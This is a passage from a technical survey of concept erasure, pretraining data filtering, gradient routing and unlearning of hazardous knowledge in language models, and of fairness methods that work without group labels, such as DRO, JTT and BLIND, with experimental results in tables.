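- Separation adds the average of (**z**ᵢ·**z**ⱼ)¹⁰⁰ over pairs of colours. This is 0.37 when the cosine between two colours is 0.99 and almost nothing when it is 0.9, so it only pushes apart colours that nearly coincide.
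- Repulsion, which only some of the models use, pushes every colour away from the first dimension by adding the square of its first coordinate. It also penalises colours that point towards −**v**. Neither part needs labels.

The labels were sparse and noisy. Pure red was labelled only 8% of the time, and other colours were labelled less often the further they were from red. On average, a model saw 83 labelled examples out of 96,064, or 0.09%. But the examples were drawn repeatedly from a grid of 512 colours, so the model saw each colour almost 190 times. Labelling the same percentage of a large collection of varied documents would be a much harder test.

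After training, the researchers removed red in two ways. One subtracts the red component from the representation each time the model runs. The other permanently sets the weights into and out of the red dimension to zero. The table gives the resulting increase in squared error. Replacing red with mid-grey would give 0.25, and replacing it with a random colour would give about 0.33.

| Training | How red was removed | Error for red | Error for cyan |
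|---|---|---|---|
| Without repulsion | Subtracting the component | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Without repulsion | Zeroing the weights | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| With repulsion | Subtracting the component | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| With repulsion | Zeroing the weights | 0.34 | 0.00 |

Lime, purple, black, grey and white were unaffected throughout. Deleting the first dimension damaged cyan because cyan is the opposite of red, and without repulsion the model had put it at the opposite end of the same axis, near (−1, 0, 0, 0). Zeroing that dimension leaves the vectors for red and cyan close to zero, and rescaling them to length 1 then points them in an arbitrary direction. The subtraction method did not damage cyan because it acts only on colours that point towards red. Repulsion moved cyan off the axis during training, so the researchers could then delete the dimension without damaging cyan.

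This demonstration is clean, but the problem is very small. The networks have one or two hidden layers of 10 or 16 units, and the concept has an exact definition. Fraser and Wielopolski expect language to be harder, because the meaning of a concept depends on context and people disagree about labels. Gradient masking, which also reserves part of a network for unwanted material, has been applied to language models.

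The results in the table also come from the best of 60 training runs. The researchers scored each run by how well the damage to each colour followed its similarity to red, with 1 being a perfect fit. Subtraction averaged 0.95 and varied little between runs, but zeroing the weights averaged 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.15. Choosing the best run this way requires knowing how red every test colour is. That is easy for colours, but for a hazardous topic it would require the kind of labelling that the method is meant to avoid. The researchers also had to change the strength of the penalties by hand during training, and could find no fixed settings that worked.

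Deleting the dimension may not hide the concept completely. Fraser and Wielopolski warn that the encoder's output, before rescaling, could be unusually small for red inputs, and that someone could use this to work out which concept was removed.

### When the anchor is unrepresentative

These methods need few labels, but each requires the developer to know something else beforehand.

| Method | What the developer must know |
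|---|---|
| Word pairs | Pairs that differ mainly in the attribute, and which words may keep it |
| SANER | The groups, and lists of words for each |
| Concept activation vectors | Labels for some examples of the kind the model will meet |
| AMSAL | The possible values and roughly how common each is |
| Sparse Concept Anchoring | The concept, before training starts, and some labelled examples of it |

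If that knowledge is skewed, more data of the same kind will not help. With the four points from earlier, the trusted examples of one group might all come from (2, 1) and those of the other from (−2, −1). Every label would be correct, but the difference between the two averages would be (4, 2). This is the same tilted direction that the biased proxy produced, so erasure would again leave the group partly readable. A sample of volunteers could easily be skewed like this, for instance if the members of a minority who agree to state their race are mostly the richer ones.

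A wrong total can do the same damage to AMSAL. Suppose the developer uses a national figure to set one group's share at 25%, when the group is really 50% of the developer's customers. The assignment with the highest covariance then gives the label +1 only to people at (2, 1), and Ω comes out as (1, 0.5), the same tilted direction as before. Allowing the group to be 30% larger than stated reduces the tilt but doesn't remove it.

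Real anchors often fail to transfer to other datasets. When Schröder and colleagues trained concept activation vectors on other datasets and tested them on the biographies, the F1 score fell from 0.91 to 0.45. The concept bottleneck's score fell from 0.92 to 0.11. Directions learned from texts that mention race scored 0.08 or less at recognising African American dialect in tweets. Datasets may use the label "race" for whether a text is about Black people or for whether its author is Black, which are different properties.

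Labels from another language can fail too. *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure* (Shao, Ziser and colleagues, 2025) tested SAL on biographies in English, German and French. With representations from Llama-3.1-8B, German labels cut the gap between men and women in German from 26.8 to 21.6 percentage points, while English labels left it at 27.0. In French, the gap fell from 25.0 to 19.3 with French labels but was 25.1 with English ones. The paper's own method, which erases directions from several languages in turn, still left gaps of 27.2 in German and 24.5 in French when it had no labels in the target language. With a multilingual version of BERT, though, English labels worked better on German than German labels did.

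A concept may not have a single direction, even within one model and one language. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) compared the directions that most effectively promoted a given concept in different contexts. These directions were nearly perpendicular in early layers, and the cosine between them was still below 0.2 in later layers of most models, so projecting out one would leave the others almost intact. The experiments were about steering a model towards a concept, and a direction that works well for that may not be the one that best reveals an attribute to a probe. The results still give a developer good reason to draw its trusted examples from many contexts.

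## Training language models when only some hazardous text is labelled

A developer that wants a chatbot to know biology but not how to make weapons also has only a limited set of trusted examples. Experts can label thousands of documents as hazardous, but pretraining, when a language model learns to predict text, uses at least hundreds of millions of documents. Researchers use "forget data" to mean text whose content the model should not learn, and "retain data" to mean text whose content it should learn. The simplest approach is to train a classifier on the expert labels, run it over all the documents, and delete whatever it flags before pretraining starts.

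### What a filter misses

Nobody can perfectly label all the text used to train a language model. Developers rely on keyword lists and small classifiers, which often miss passages whose meaning depends on context. The hazardous part may also be only a few sentences in an otherwise harmless document. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French although its training documents were in English, because a few of them quoted French phrases.

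A filter with a small error rate can still leave a lot of hazardous text in the training data. Suppose 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words) are hazardous, or 1% of a trillion-token dataset. A filter that catches 98% of them misses 200 million, about as much text as 2,000 books.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a classifier for hazardous biology in *Deep Ignorance*. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), when this classifier catches 98% of hazardous text, only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. At that precision, removing 9.8 billion hazardous tokens would also remove about 12.5 billion harmless ones.

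O'Brien and colleagues chose to delete too much text rather than too little. Their pipeline first flags documents that contain at least two terms from a list of technical words, and the other documents, about 92%, pass without further checks. The classifier can then review the flagged documents, but for the main stage of pretraining the team deleted all of them, 8.42% of the total.

"Deep Ignorance" describes models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) trained on the text left after filtering. These models did badly on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions whose biology is related to weapons but not itself dangerous, and were no worse at unrelated tasks. They also resisted fine-tuning, or further training, on up to 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. However, they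 could still use hazardous information in the prompt.

An imperfect filter can therefore work well, at least in models of this size. Shilov and colleagues worry that larger models learn more from each example, and so would learn more from the same 200 million tokens the filter missed.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

If a long document contains a few hazardous sentences, a filter that works on whole documents must either keep those sentences or discard the rest of the document with them. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge because their models, which had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities. They tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving nearby subjects such as biology.

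A token can be filtered by loss masking or by removal. In loss masking, the model still reads the token as context but does not learn to predict it. In removal, a marker replaces the token, so the model never sees the original.

Labels for individual tokens are hard to get, because people normally label whole documents. Rathi and Radford derived theirs from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. They did this in three steps:

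1. They took about 16,000 features from a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model. Language models described each feature and judged whether it was medical, which left 600 features after a quality check.
2. They labelled a token medical if at least two of these features responded to it very strongly, at least four standard deviations above their average.
3. They extended the label to any neighbouring token that activated at least one medical feature, and repeated this until nothing changed. In "insert the catheter", this is meant to capture the whole phrase and not just the last word.

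Running a 9-billion-parameter model over all the pretraining text would take too much compute, so a much smaller classifier was trained on 8.2 million labelled tokens. This classifier uses the context on both sides of a token and can distinguish a biological virus from a computer virus. It reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web text.

Token filtering was far more effective than document filtering. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

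The filtered models could still recognise medicine as a topic, since linear probes could tell medical tokens from others almost as well in these models as in an unfiltered one. After both were given the same training to refuse medical questions, the model trained with token removal refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model. The token-removal model came close to meeting the knowledge constraint but clearly failed the readout constraint.

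### When the filter's labels are wrong

To see how much labelling errors matter, Rathi and Radford randomly swapped some of the classifier's labels before filtering. The classifier already disagreed with the sparse-autoencoder labels on 11% of tokens, so swapping a share *r* of its labels gives an error rate of

0.11(1 − *r*) + 0.89*r*

Swapping a tenth of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. In models of up to 521 million parameters, the first extra errors did the most damage, and further errors made little difference once the labels were poor.

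Random errors do much more harm in filtering than in linear erasure, where they cancel out as the sample grows. Every hazardous token a filter misses stays in the training data, and a larger dataset contains more of these missed tokens.

A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by making it flag more text. In the trillion-token example, a cautious setting might flag 90% of the hazardous text and 2% of the harmless text, leaving 1 billion hazardous tokens and about 970 billion harmless ones. A more aggressive setting might flag 99.5% of the hazardous text and 40% of the harmless text, leaving 50 million hazardous tokens and 594 billion harmless ones. This leaves one-twentieth as much hazardous text as the cautious setting, and about 61% as much harmless text.

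Rathi and Radford argue that a large enough model can learn what it needs from the harmless text that remains after filtering. When they varied the share of tokens removed, more aggressive filtering gave a better trade-off between removing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge as models grew, although it also made the models worse at everything. They used their best classifier for this, and a poor classifier set to flag more text might still miss an unusual kind of hazardous document almost entirely.

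Token classifiers can also learn from imprecise labels. Rathi and Radford gave every token the label of the document or sentence it came from, so that even "the" counted as medical in a medical article. Classifiers trained on these coarse labels were only slightly worse. In another test, a 13-million-parameter model labelled the training data for a larger one. The larger token classifier became more accurate than the small model that labelled its data, but the larger document classifier became less accurate.

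They do not explain the difference, but a likely reason is that errors in token labels average out. "The" appears in both medical and non-medical documents, so its labels conflict and the classifier learns to ignore it, while "catheter" appears mostly in medical ones. A document classifier has only one label per document, and if the small model mislabels a whole type of document, there are no correct labels for that type to offset the error.

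### Reserving part of the network

Filtering treats everything the classifier misses as harmless. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method meant to limit the effect of the missed text on the model. During training, a gradient specifies how each of the network's parameters should change to reduce the error. Gradient routing blocks parts of the gradient depending on the text, so the developer can choose which parameters learn from which documents.

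Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), the version that Shilov and colleagues published in December 2025, works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for forget data. In one experiment this was one of 32 attention heads, which combine information from different positions in the text, and 64 of 2,048 hidden units.
2. When the model trains on text labelled as forget data, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the reserved parameters change.
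3. When it trains on text that is confidently harmless, the reserved parameters are switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
4. When the label is uncertain, training proceeds normally and every parameter can change.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

The confident labels guide how the model learns from the much larger body of uncertain text. In the experiments, 75% to 90% of the retain data went into the uncertain group.

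### How unlabelled text ends up in the reserved part

Cloud and colleagues proposed that much of what a network learns from unlabelled hazardous text is stored in its reserved part rather than in the rest of the network, an effect they call absorption. Labelled examples first create features in the reserved part that help to predict hazardous text. Those features are also active when the network processes unlabelled hazardous text, so its predictions are already fairly good and little error is left for the other parameters to correct.

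A network with two parameters is enough to show this. Suppose *r* is in the ordinary part and *s* is in the reserved part, and both start at zero. The network predicts hazardous text perfectly when *r* + *s* = 1. Each training step changes the parameters by a small amount proportional to the remaining error, 1 − *r* − *s*. Labelled text changes only *s*, and unlabelled text changes both equally.

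If all the labelled text came first, *s* would reach 1 on its own, leaving no error for the unlabelled text to correct. If labelled and unlabelled texts alternate, *s* moves at every step and *r* at every second step, so training ends near *s* = 2/3 and *r* = 1/3. Deleting *s* then leaves a third of the knowledge. Filtering out the labelled half and training on the rest until *r* reached 1 would leave all of it.

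Cloud and colleagues saw the effect in a small model trained on children's stories. The forget data were stories that mentioned forests or trees. Whenever some of those stories lacked labels, gradient routing removed more of the topic than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at other stories. In a separate model, they routed only the word "California" to one dimension of the representation, and words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that dimension.

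The results were less clear in their largest test, where they routed 20 virology-related words to a reserved part of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting that part worsened the model's predictions on ordinary text even more than on hazardous biology, so they had to repair it with further training. After the repair and brief retraining on two hazardous-biology documents, the prediction error was 0.18 above its original level on hazardous biology and 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

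Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly in a trained SGTM model. They turned off all masking and measured how strongly each text would change each part of the network. Forget data mostly changed the reserved parameters, as the theory predicts, but the ordinary parameters responded almost as strongly to forget data as to retain data. They suspect that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size, but did not test this.

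### Spanish stories and Wikipedia biology

Their first experiment used Spanish as a harmless stand-in for hazardous text, with perfect labels. They had a language model translate a collection of simple English stories into Spanish, then trained a 64-million-parameter model on both languages while trying to keep it from learning Spanish. To imitate a classifier's mistakes, they put some of the Spanish text in the uncertain group.

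When 20% of the Spanish text lacked labels, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. This share stayed at or below 2% until more than 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. With filtering, the share is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

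SGTM removed Spanish better than filtering did at every non-zero error rate the researchers considered, but it made the model slightly worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish hidden, the SGTM model's English was about as good as that of a filtered model 80% of the way through training.

This is an easy test of absorption because the hidden Spanish closely resembled the labelled Spanish. Text that a real classifier misses probably differs from the text it catches, just as the customers BISG mislabels differ from those it labels correctly. A document that uses unfamiliar terms might not activate the reserved features.

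The second experiment is more realistic in this respect. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using topic labels from Wikipedia's own classifier. Articles on medicine or chemistry also contain biology, so some of it goes unlabelled even when the article labels are correct. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which deleted only biology articles, and a strict one, which also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

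The researchers expressed the results as compute penalties. A penalty of 38% means that an ordinary model would need 38% less compute to do equally well. The penalty on biology was 99% for SGTM and 95% to 96% for the filters. The table gives the penalties on subjects the developer wanted to keep, and the number of biology tokens needed to return each model to the level of an unfiltered one.

| Method | Penalty on related subjects | Penalty on general knowledge | Biology tokens to relearn |
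|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| SGTM | 38% | about 6% | 92 million |
| RMU | – | – | 13 million |

SGTM kept more knowledge of medicine and chemistry than the strict filter and removed more knowledge of biology than either filter. But it lost about 6% of the compute spent on general knowledge. The filters improved general knowledge because the models trained on other articles in the time saved.

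### Relearning as a measurement

A model with a high error on biology may still have the knowledge but have stopped using it. To help check for this, researchers fine-tune the model on forget data and count the tokens it needs to match a model that was never restricted. If the knowledge is still there, the model will need few tokens.

The last row of the table is a good example. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on a model that has already finished training. It changes the model's parameters to minimise

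average of ‖φ(*t*) − *c***u**‖² over forget data + α × average of ‖φ(*t*) − φ₀(*t*)‖² over retain data

Here φ(*t*) is the model's representation of a token at a chosen layer, φ₀(*t*) is that representation before unlearning, and **u** is a fixed random direction. The number *c* sets how far RMU pushes the representations of forget data, and α sets how firmly it holds the others in place. RMU scrambles the model's processing of hazardous text, but Shilov and colleagues undid this with only 13 million tokens.

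The SGTM model took 350 fine-tuning steps (92 million tokens) to relearn biology, the same as the strictly filtered model and only slightly more than the weakly filtered one, which took 325. Part of this durability could come from SGTM producing a slightly weaker model. It took about as long to relearn biology as a partly trained, weakly filtered model with equal general knowledge. SGTM's advantage over filtering is therefore in what the model knows before fine-tuning, rather than in how long it takes to relearn biology.

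*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation for why unlearning is so easy to reverse. The researchers used masked training to store the personal details of invented people in known parameters of models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, then applied existing unlearning methods. The models stopped giving out the details, but the methods had mostly changed the wrong parameters, and the details could resurface. When the researchers directed a simple unlearning method to the right parameters, it erased the details and the erasure held up much better. Developers normally don't know where a model stores something, but gradient routing lets them choose the location in advance.

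### Separate modules for separate topics

A vaccine laboratory may need the virology that a developer wants to keep from the public. With filtering, the developer would have to train a separate model for each combination of subjects. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended gradient routing to this problem with a method called GRAM. GRAM adds a small module to every layer for each restricted subject, and the developer can switch each module on or off after training.

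In GRAM, text labelled as belonging to a restricted subject always updates that subject's module, but only sometimes updates the shared part of the network. Unlabelled text updates all the modules and the shared part. The main experiments covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. With complete labels, GRAM closely matched models trained separately on filtered data, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. It provided five combinations of subjects for a fifth of the compute needed to train a separate model for each.

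GRAM's advantage over filtering appeared when the researchers labelled only half the training data. For each method, they calculated a compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training compute needed to match that method's error on the restricted subjects. A lower ratio is better because it means the model learned less about those subjects. The ratio was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering.

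Much of the 0.60 ratio probably reflects a general command of language rather than remaining knowledge of the subject. In a simpler test on children's stories, a filtered model scored 0.65 on a topic that the filter had removed completely. Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's advantage to absorption, though they have not tested this directly. The subjects they chose for the models are closer to real hazards than Spanish is, but they measured only how well the models predicted research papers and code, not whether the models could help anyone do something dangerous.

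### Moving knowledge in a finished model

All these methods have to begin before pretraining, so they can't help a developer who already has a trained model. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (October 2026) describe REX, a method that tries to move hazardous knowledge after a model has been trained. It works on mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks called experts. A component called a router chooses a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5, one of the models they tested, has 256 experts in each layer. The router chooses eight for each token, and one more is always on.

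REX finds the experts that hazardous text activates more than ordinary text does, and adds copies of them to the model. Further training follows rules much like SGTM's. Hazardous text updates only the new experts, ordinary text cannot be routed to them, and extra penalties train the router to send hazardous text to them. The developer then removes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to reduce any hazardous knowledge that remains.

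Jin and colleagues tested REX on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing scores 25%. The original Qwen3.5 scored 83.2%. After REX, it scored 80.8% with the new experts in place and 32.4% without them. Its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, with much of the loss in biology and health.

They then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with life-science material left out, to see whether the knowledge would return.

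| Version of Qwen3.5 | Biology score before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU, the best rival method before fine-tuning | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| REX, new experts removed before fine-tuning | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| REX, new experts put back for fine-tuning, then removed | 32.4% | 42.8% |

The headline result of 42.8% depends on the developer putting the hazardous experts back during fine-tuning so that they can absorb whatever the model relearns. Someone who downloads the public version does not have those experts, so 63.0% is a better guide for that case. That figure comes from fine-tuning on harmless material without trying to recover anything. REX did better than RMU in both cases.

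Moving the knowledge is also not enough to remove it. In a test on another model, Intern-S2, gradient masking alone left the score at 68.4% after the new experts were removed and before the RMU cleanup. The full set of training rules lowered this only to 64.3%, and the cleanup then lowered it to 29.6%. SGTM's kind of masking controls where new knowledge goes, but does little about knowledge that has already spread through the network. REX also depends on a collection of hazardous documents and treats ordinary web text as harmless. These experiments do not show what happens if some of the hazardous text is unlabelled.

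### Training against the topic

Filtering discards the hazardous documents it finds, but *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) uses some of them in training. The method, again tested with medicine as a harmless stand-in, removes the most medical fifth of the pretraining text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step in the opposite direction on the most medical documents, so that the model gets worse at predicting them.

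They measured how many tokens of medical research text each model needed to match an unfiltered one. At about 1 billion parameters, the figures were:

| Method | Medical tokens to relearn |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Filtering followed by RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| DETER | 2.09 million |

DETER needed about 20 times as much relearning as filtering, up from three times at 113 million parameters. But 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the pretraining text, and every method tested eventually failed.

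These figures are also far below the 85 to 92 million tokens in the Wikipedia experiment, even for plain filtering, but the counts are not comparable because the two experiments used different subjects, filters and targets. The unfiltered model in Glarou and Jaggi's test had learned medicine mainly from web pages, and a little fine-tuning on research papers may have taught the other models the papers' style as well as their content. Comparisons between methods within one experiment are much more reliable.

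The optimiser, which turns gradients into parameter changes, keeps a running record of past gradients. When ordinary training and suppression shared one record, the error on medical text rose much further than with separate records. But this extra apparent forgetting was very shallow, and almost all of the extra error vanished within the first few steps of fine-tuning. Keeping separate records also did far less damage to the model's performance on biology.

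DETER may be especially sensitive to wrong labels. If the classifier misses a medical document, the model learns from it, and suppression helps only if its effects spread beyond the documents it uses. If the classifier wrongly puts a harmless document among the most medical ones, the model not only loses that document but also trains against its content. Glarou and Jaggi did not vary the classifier's quality, so it is unclear how much of the twentyfold advantage would remain at the 44% precision that Shilov and colleagues cite for hazardous biology.

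## Using the model's own errors instead of labels

Every method so far needs some information about the guarded attribute, such as surnames, profile text, population totals or labelled documents. A developer with none of these still has the correct answers for the model's main task, and so can see which training examples the model gets wrong. If the mistakes fall mostly on one group, correcting them should help that group, even if nobody knows which group it is.

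Researchers usually judge these methods by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Many of the tests use two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. Waterbirds contains pictures of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto photographs of water or land, and 95% of the training birds have the matching background. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognise blond hair. Blond men make up less than 1% of its training images. In *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (Arefin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an ordinary classifier reaches 97% accuracy on Waterbirds and 95% on CelebA, but only 63% and 48% on the worst group.

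### Minimising the worst loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of error, over all the training examples. A small group contributes little to that average, so a model can serve it badly at little cost. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, used distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) to prevent this. DRO minimises

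worst-case loss = max over *Q* of (average loss under *Q*), where *D*(*Q*, *P*) ≤ *r*

Here *P* is the actual population and *Q* is the same population with some people counted more heavily than others. *D* is the chi-squared divergence, the average of (*Q*/*P* − 1)², which measures how far the weights have moved. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that if every group makes up at least a share α of the population, setting *r* to (1/α − 1)² guarantees that no group's average loss exceeds the worst-case loss. The developer needs to know only the size of the smallest group it wants to protect, not what the groups are or how many there are.

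A simpler version of DRO minimises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss on the share α of examples with the highest losses. Suppose there are ten customers and α is 0.2. Model A has a loss of 0.1 on eight customers and 0.9 on the other two, an average of 0.26. Model B has a loss of 0.3 on eight and 0.4 on two, an average of 0.32. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so A is the better model by that measure. CVaR averages only the two highest losses, which gives 0.9 for A and 0.4 for B, so B is better by CVaR. Under B, no group of two or more customers can have an average loss above 0.4.

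The guarantee can be loose. If the real minority under model A is two customers with losses of 0.9 and 0.1, its average loss is 0.5, well below the bound. Hashimoto and colleagues note that the bound is tighter when losses vary much more between groups than within them. Protecting very small groups also makes the method sensitive to label noise. If α is 0.01 and 2% of the task labels are wrong, the worst 1% of examples could all be mislabelled.

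Their main concern was that a model that works worse for some users can drive them away. Suppose a service must choose a single number, and each user's loss is their distance from that number. One group of users is at −1 and the other at +1. If 51% are at −1, the service minimises the average loss by choosing −1, which leaves the other group with a loss of 2. Some of those users then leave, so the group counts for even less when the next model is trained. If the service instead minimised the worst-off group's loss, it would choose 0 and everyone would have a loss of 1. In a simulation of a classifier whose two groups of users began equal in size and accuracy, ordinary training left almost nobody in one group after 500 rounds. DRO prevented this kind of decline, and in a test of text autocompletion it made minority users more satisfied.

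### Giving mistakes more weight

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, used a second model, called the adversary, to set the weights. The adversary calculates each example's weight from its ordinary features and its task label:

min over the main model, max over the adversary, of Σ weight(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) × loss(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)

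Adversarially reweighted learning (ARL) trains an adversary to weight examples so as to raise the loss, and trains the main model to lower that weighted loss. A simple adversary can raise the weight of a recognisable kind of example, such as young applicants with irregular incomes, but it cannot easily single out mislabelled examples scattered through the data. ARL improved AUROC for the worst-served protected groups on several datasets and beat the alternatives of the time.

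Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a method (JTT) without an adversary:

1. Train an ordinary classifier for a limited number of steps, *T*.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a new classifier on data that contains each of those examples λ times and every other example once.

JTT relies on the fact that networks tend to learn easy shortcuts first. Suppose 950 bird pictures have a background that matches the bird and 50 do not, with each group split evenly between waterbirds and landbirds. A classifier that has learned to go by the background gets exactly those 50 wrong. Repeating those 50 pictures λ = 19 times gives 950 of each kind, so the background no longer predicts the bird. The first classifier's training must stop early, because a network trained for long enough can memorise every example and make no mistakes to collect.

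Label noise can spoil this too. If 50 of the pictures with matching backgrounds had wrong labels, the first classifier would appear to get them wrong, and JTT would repeat their wrong labels 19 times.

On two image tasks and two text tasks, JTT raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 percentage points over ordinary training and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. It achieved 75% of the improvement from group DRO, which uses group labels to minimise the worst group's loss. JTT also did substantially better than the CVaR version of DRO, which reselects the examples to emphasise at every step. These were strong results in 2021, but Liu and colleagues still used group labels on a small validation set to choose *T* and λ.

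### Predicting where a model will succeed

Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *BLIND*, reduced the weight of easy examples instead. While the main model trains, a second model called the success detector receives its representation of each example and predicts whether its answer will be correct. The detector doesn't receive the correct answer. If it can still predict the result, Orgad and Belinkov reason, the example probably contains a simple shortcut. BLIND changes the loss to

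(1 − *p*)^γ × ordinary loss

where *p* is the probability that the detector gave to what actually happened, whether success or failure. With γ = 2, an example with *p* = 0.5 keeps a quarter of its weight and one with *p* = 0.9 keeps a hundredth. This means that BLIND also reduces the weight of predictable failures, which JTT would increase.

Orgad and Belinkov tested BLIND on the sentiment of Twitter messages, with race as the guarded attribute, and on the *Bias in Bios* biographies. The table gives results for BERT, including those for a version of the method whose detector learns to predict race or gender from true labels. The gaps are typical differences in true-positive rate.

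| Training | Sentiment accuracy | Race gap | Occupation accuracy | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.9% | 0.267 | 86.4% | 0.136 |
| BLIND | 76.1% | 0.240 | 82.6% | 0.137 |
| Detector for race or gender | 76.2% | 0.124 | 83.4% | 0.122 |
| JTT, tuned with group labels | 76.7% | 0.194 | 84.6% | 0.136 |
| Names and gender words deleted | – | – | 86.3% | 0.123 |

BLIND narrowed the race gap by a tenth, while the version with race labels more than halved it. On the biographies, BLIND lost almost four points of accuracy without narrowing the gender gap, and deleting names and gender words worked better. BLIND did improve another measure, how strongly a person's true occupation depends on gender once the prediction is known, from 1.56 to 1.10.

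With DeBERTa, a newer language model, BLIND cut the race gap from 0.270 to 0.243 and the gender gap from 0.134 to 0.123. But a control version whose detector learned from random labels reached 0.253 and 0.129, so the success detector may have contributed only about 0.01 to each reduction.

Orgad and Belinkov also checked whether the success detector picks the same examples as the detector for race or gender. They counted an example as picked if *p* was above 0.5. The last column below is the product of the shares of examples the two detectors picked, which is the overlap expected if their choices were unrelated.

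| BERT's answers | Success detector | Race or gender detector | Both | Both, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, correct | 94% | 73% | 69% | 69% |
| Sentiment, wrong | 22% | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| Occupation, correct | 95% | 92% | 87% | 87% |
| Occupation, wrong | 33% | 98% | 32% | 32% |

The overlap is no larger than expected by chance. The success detector picks almost everything the model already gets right, apparently regardless of how clearly an example reveals race or gender. Its accuracy was 76% on sentiment and 85% on occupation, barely better than always predicting success. When BLIND works, it therefore seems to do so by stopping the model from training too much on easy examples. Even so, race and gender became harder to extract with probes as γ increased, though the trend was noisy and the information did not disappear.

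### What fewer errors leave in place

All these methods target errors, so they come closest to the parity constraint. They do not enforce the readout constraint, because a model that serves men and women equally well can still encode gender.

Methods that use the model's own errors also do little about unequal approval rates, which can exist without any errors. If an employer has always rejected qualified women and the developer uses those decisions as task labels, a model that reproduces them perfectly has zero loss on women. This may be why methods without group information barely narrowed the approval gaps in Kenfack and colleagues' tests.

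For hazardous knowledge, the same approach could be harmful. A language model predicts rare technical text badly at first, so DRO would give weapons documents extra weight and help the model learn them.

The examples the model handles badly may also belong to a different group from the one the developer wants to protect. A face classifier's mistakes might be concentrated among poorly lit photographs rather than among women. Correcting them would not help a developer that must protect women. Arefin and colleagues also report that when data contains two shortcuts, reducing a model's reliance on one can increase its reliance on the other.

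### Two worlds with identical data

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that no method can always tell from inputs and task labels alone which features a model should use. They call a feature legitimate, or invariant, if it directly causes the label, so that its relation to the label stays the same wherever the data comes from. A spurious feature's relation to the label can change.

The example uses pictures of the digits 0 and 1 in red or green. Half the pictures come from each of two sources, but nobody recorded which came from which. The table shows how often each feature matches the label in two possible worlds.

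| | Shape matches label | Colour matches label |
|---|---|---|
| World A, source 1 | 75% | 80% |
| World A, source 2 | 75% | 90% |
| World B, source 1 | 80% | 85% |
| World B, source 2 | 70% | 85% |

The legitimate feature is shape in world A and colour in world B. In both worlds, once the sources are mixed, shape matches the label in 75% of pictures and colour matches it in 85%. The combinations are also the same, with both features matching in 63.75% of pictures, only shape in 11.25%, only colour in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. An algorithm that receives only the pictures and labels must therefore produce the same model in both worlds, and that model will rely on the wrong feature in at least one.

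Lin and colleagues built both datasets and tested several methods on new pictures in which the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. Learning from Failure (LfF) trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one and gives more weight to examples that the biased model does poorly on. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) uses an ordinary model to infer which source each example came from, then looks for features that relate to the label in the same way across sources. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) also looks for such features, but uses the true sources.

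| Method | Accuracy in world A | Accuracy in world B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | 21.2% | 74.2% |
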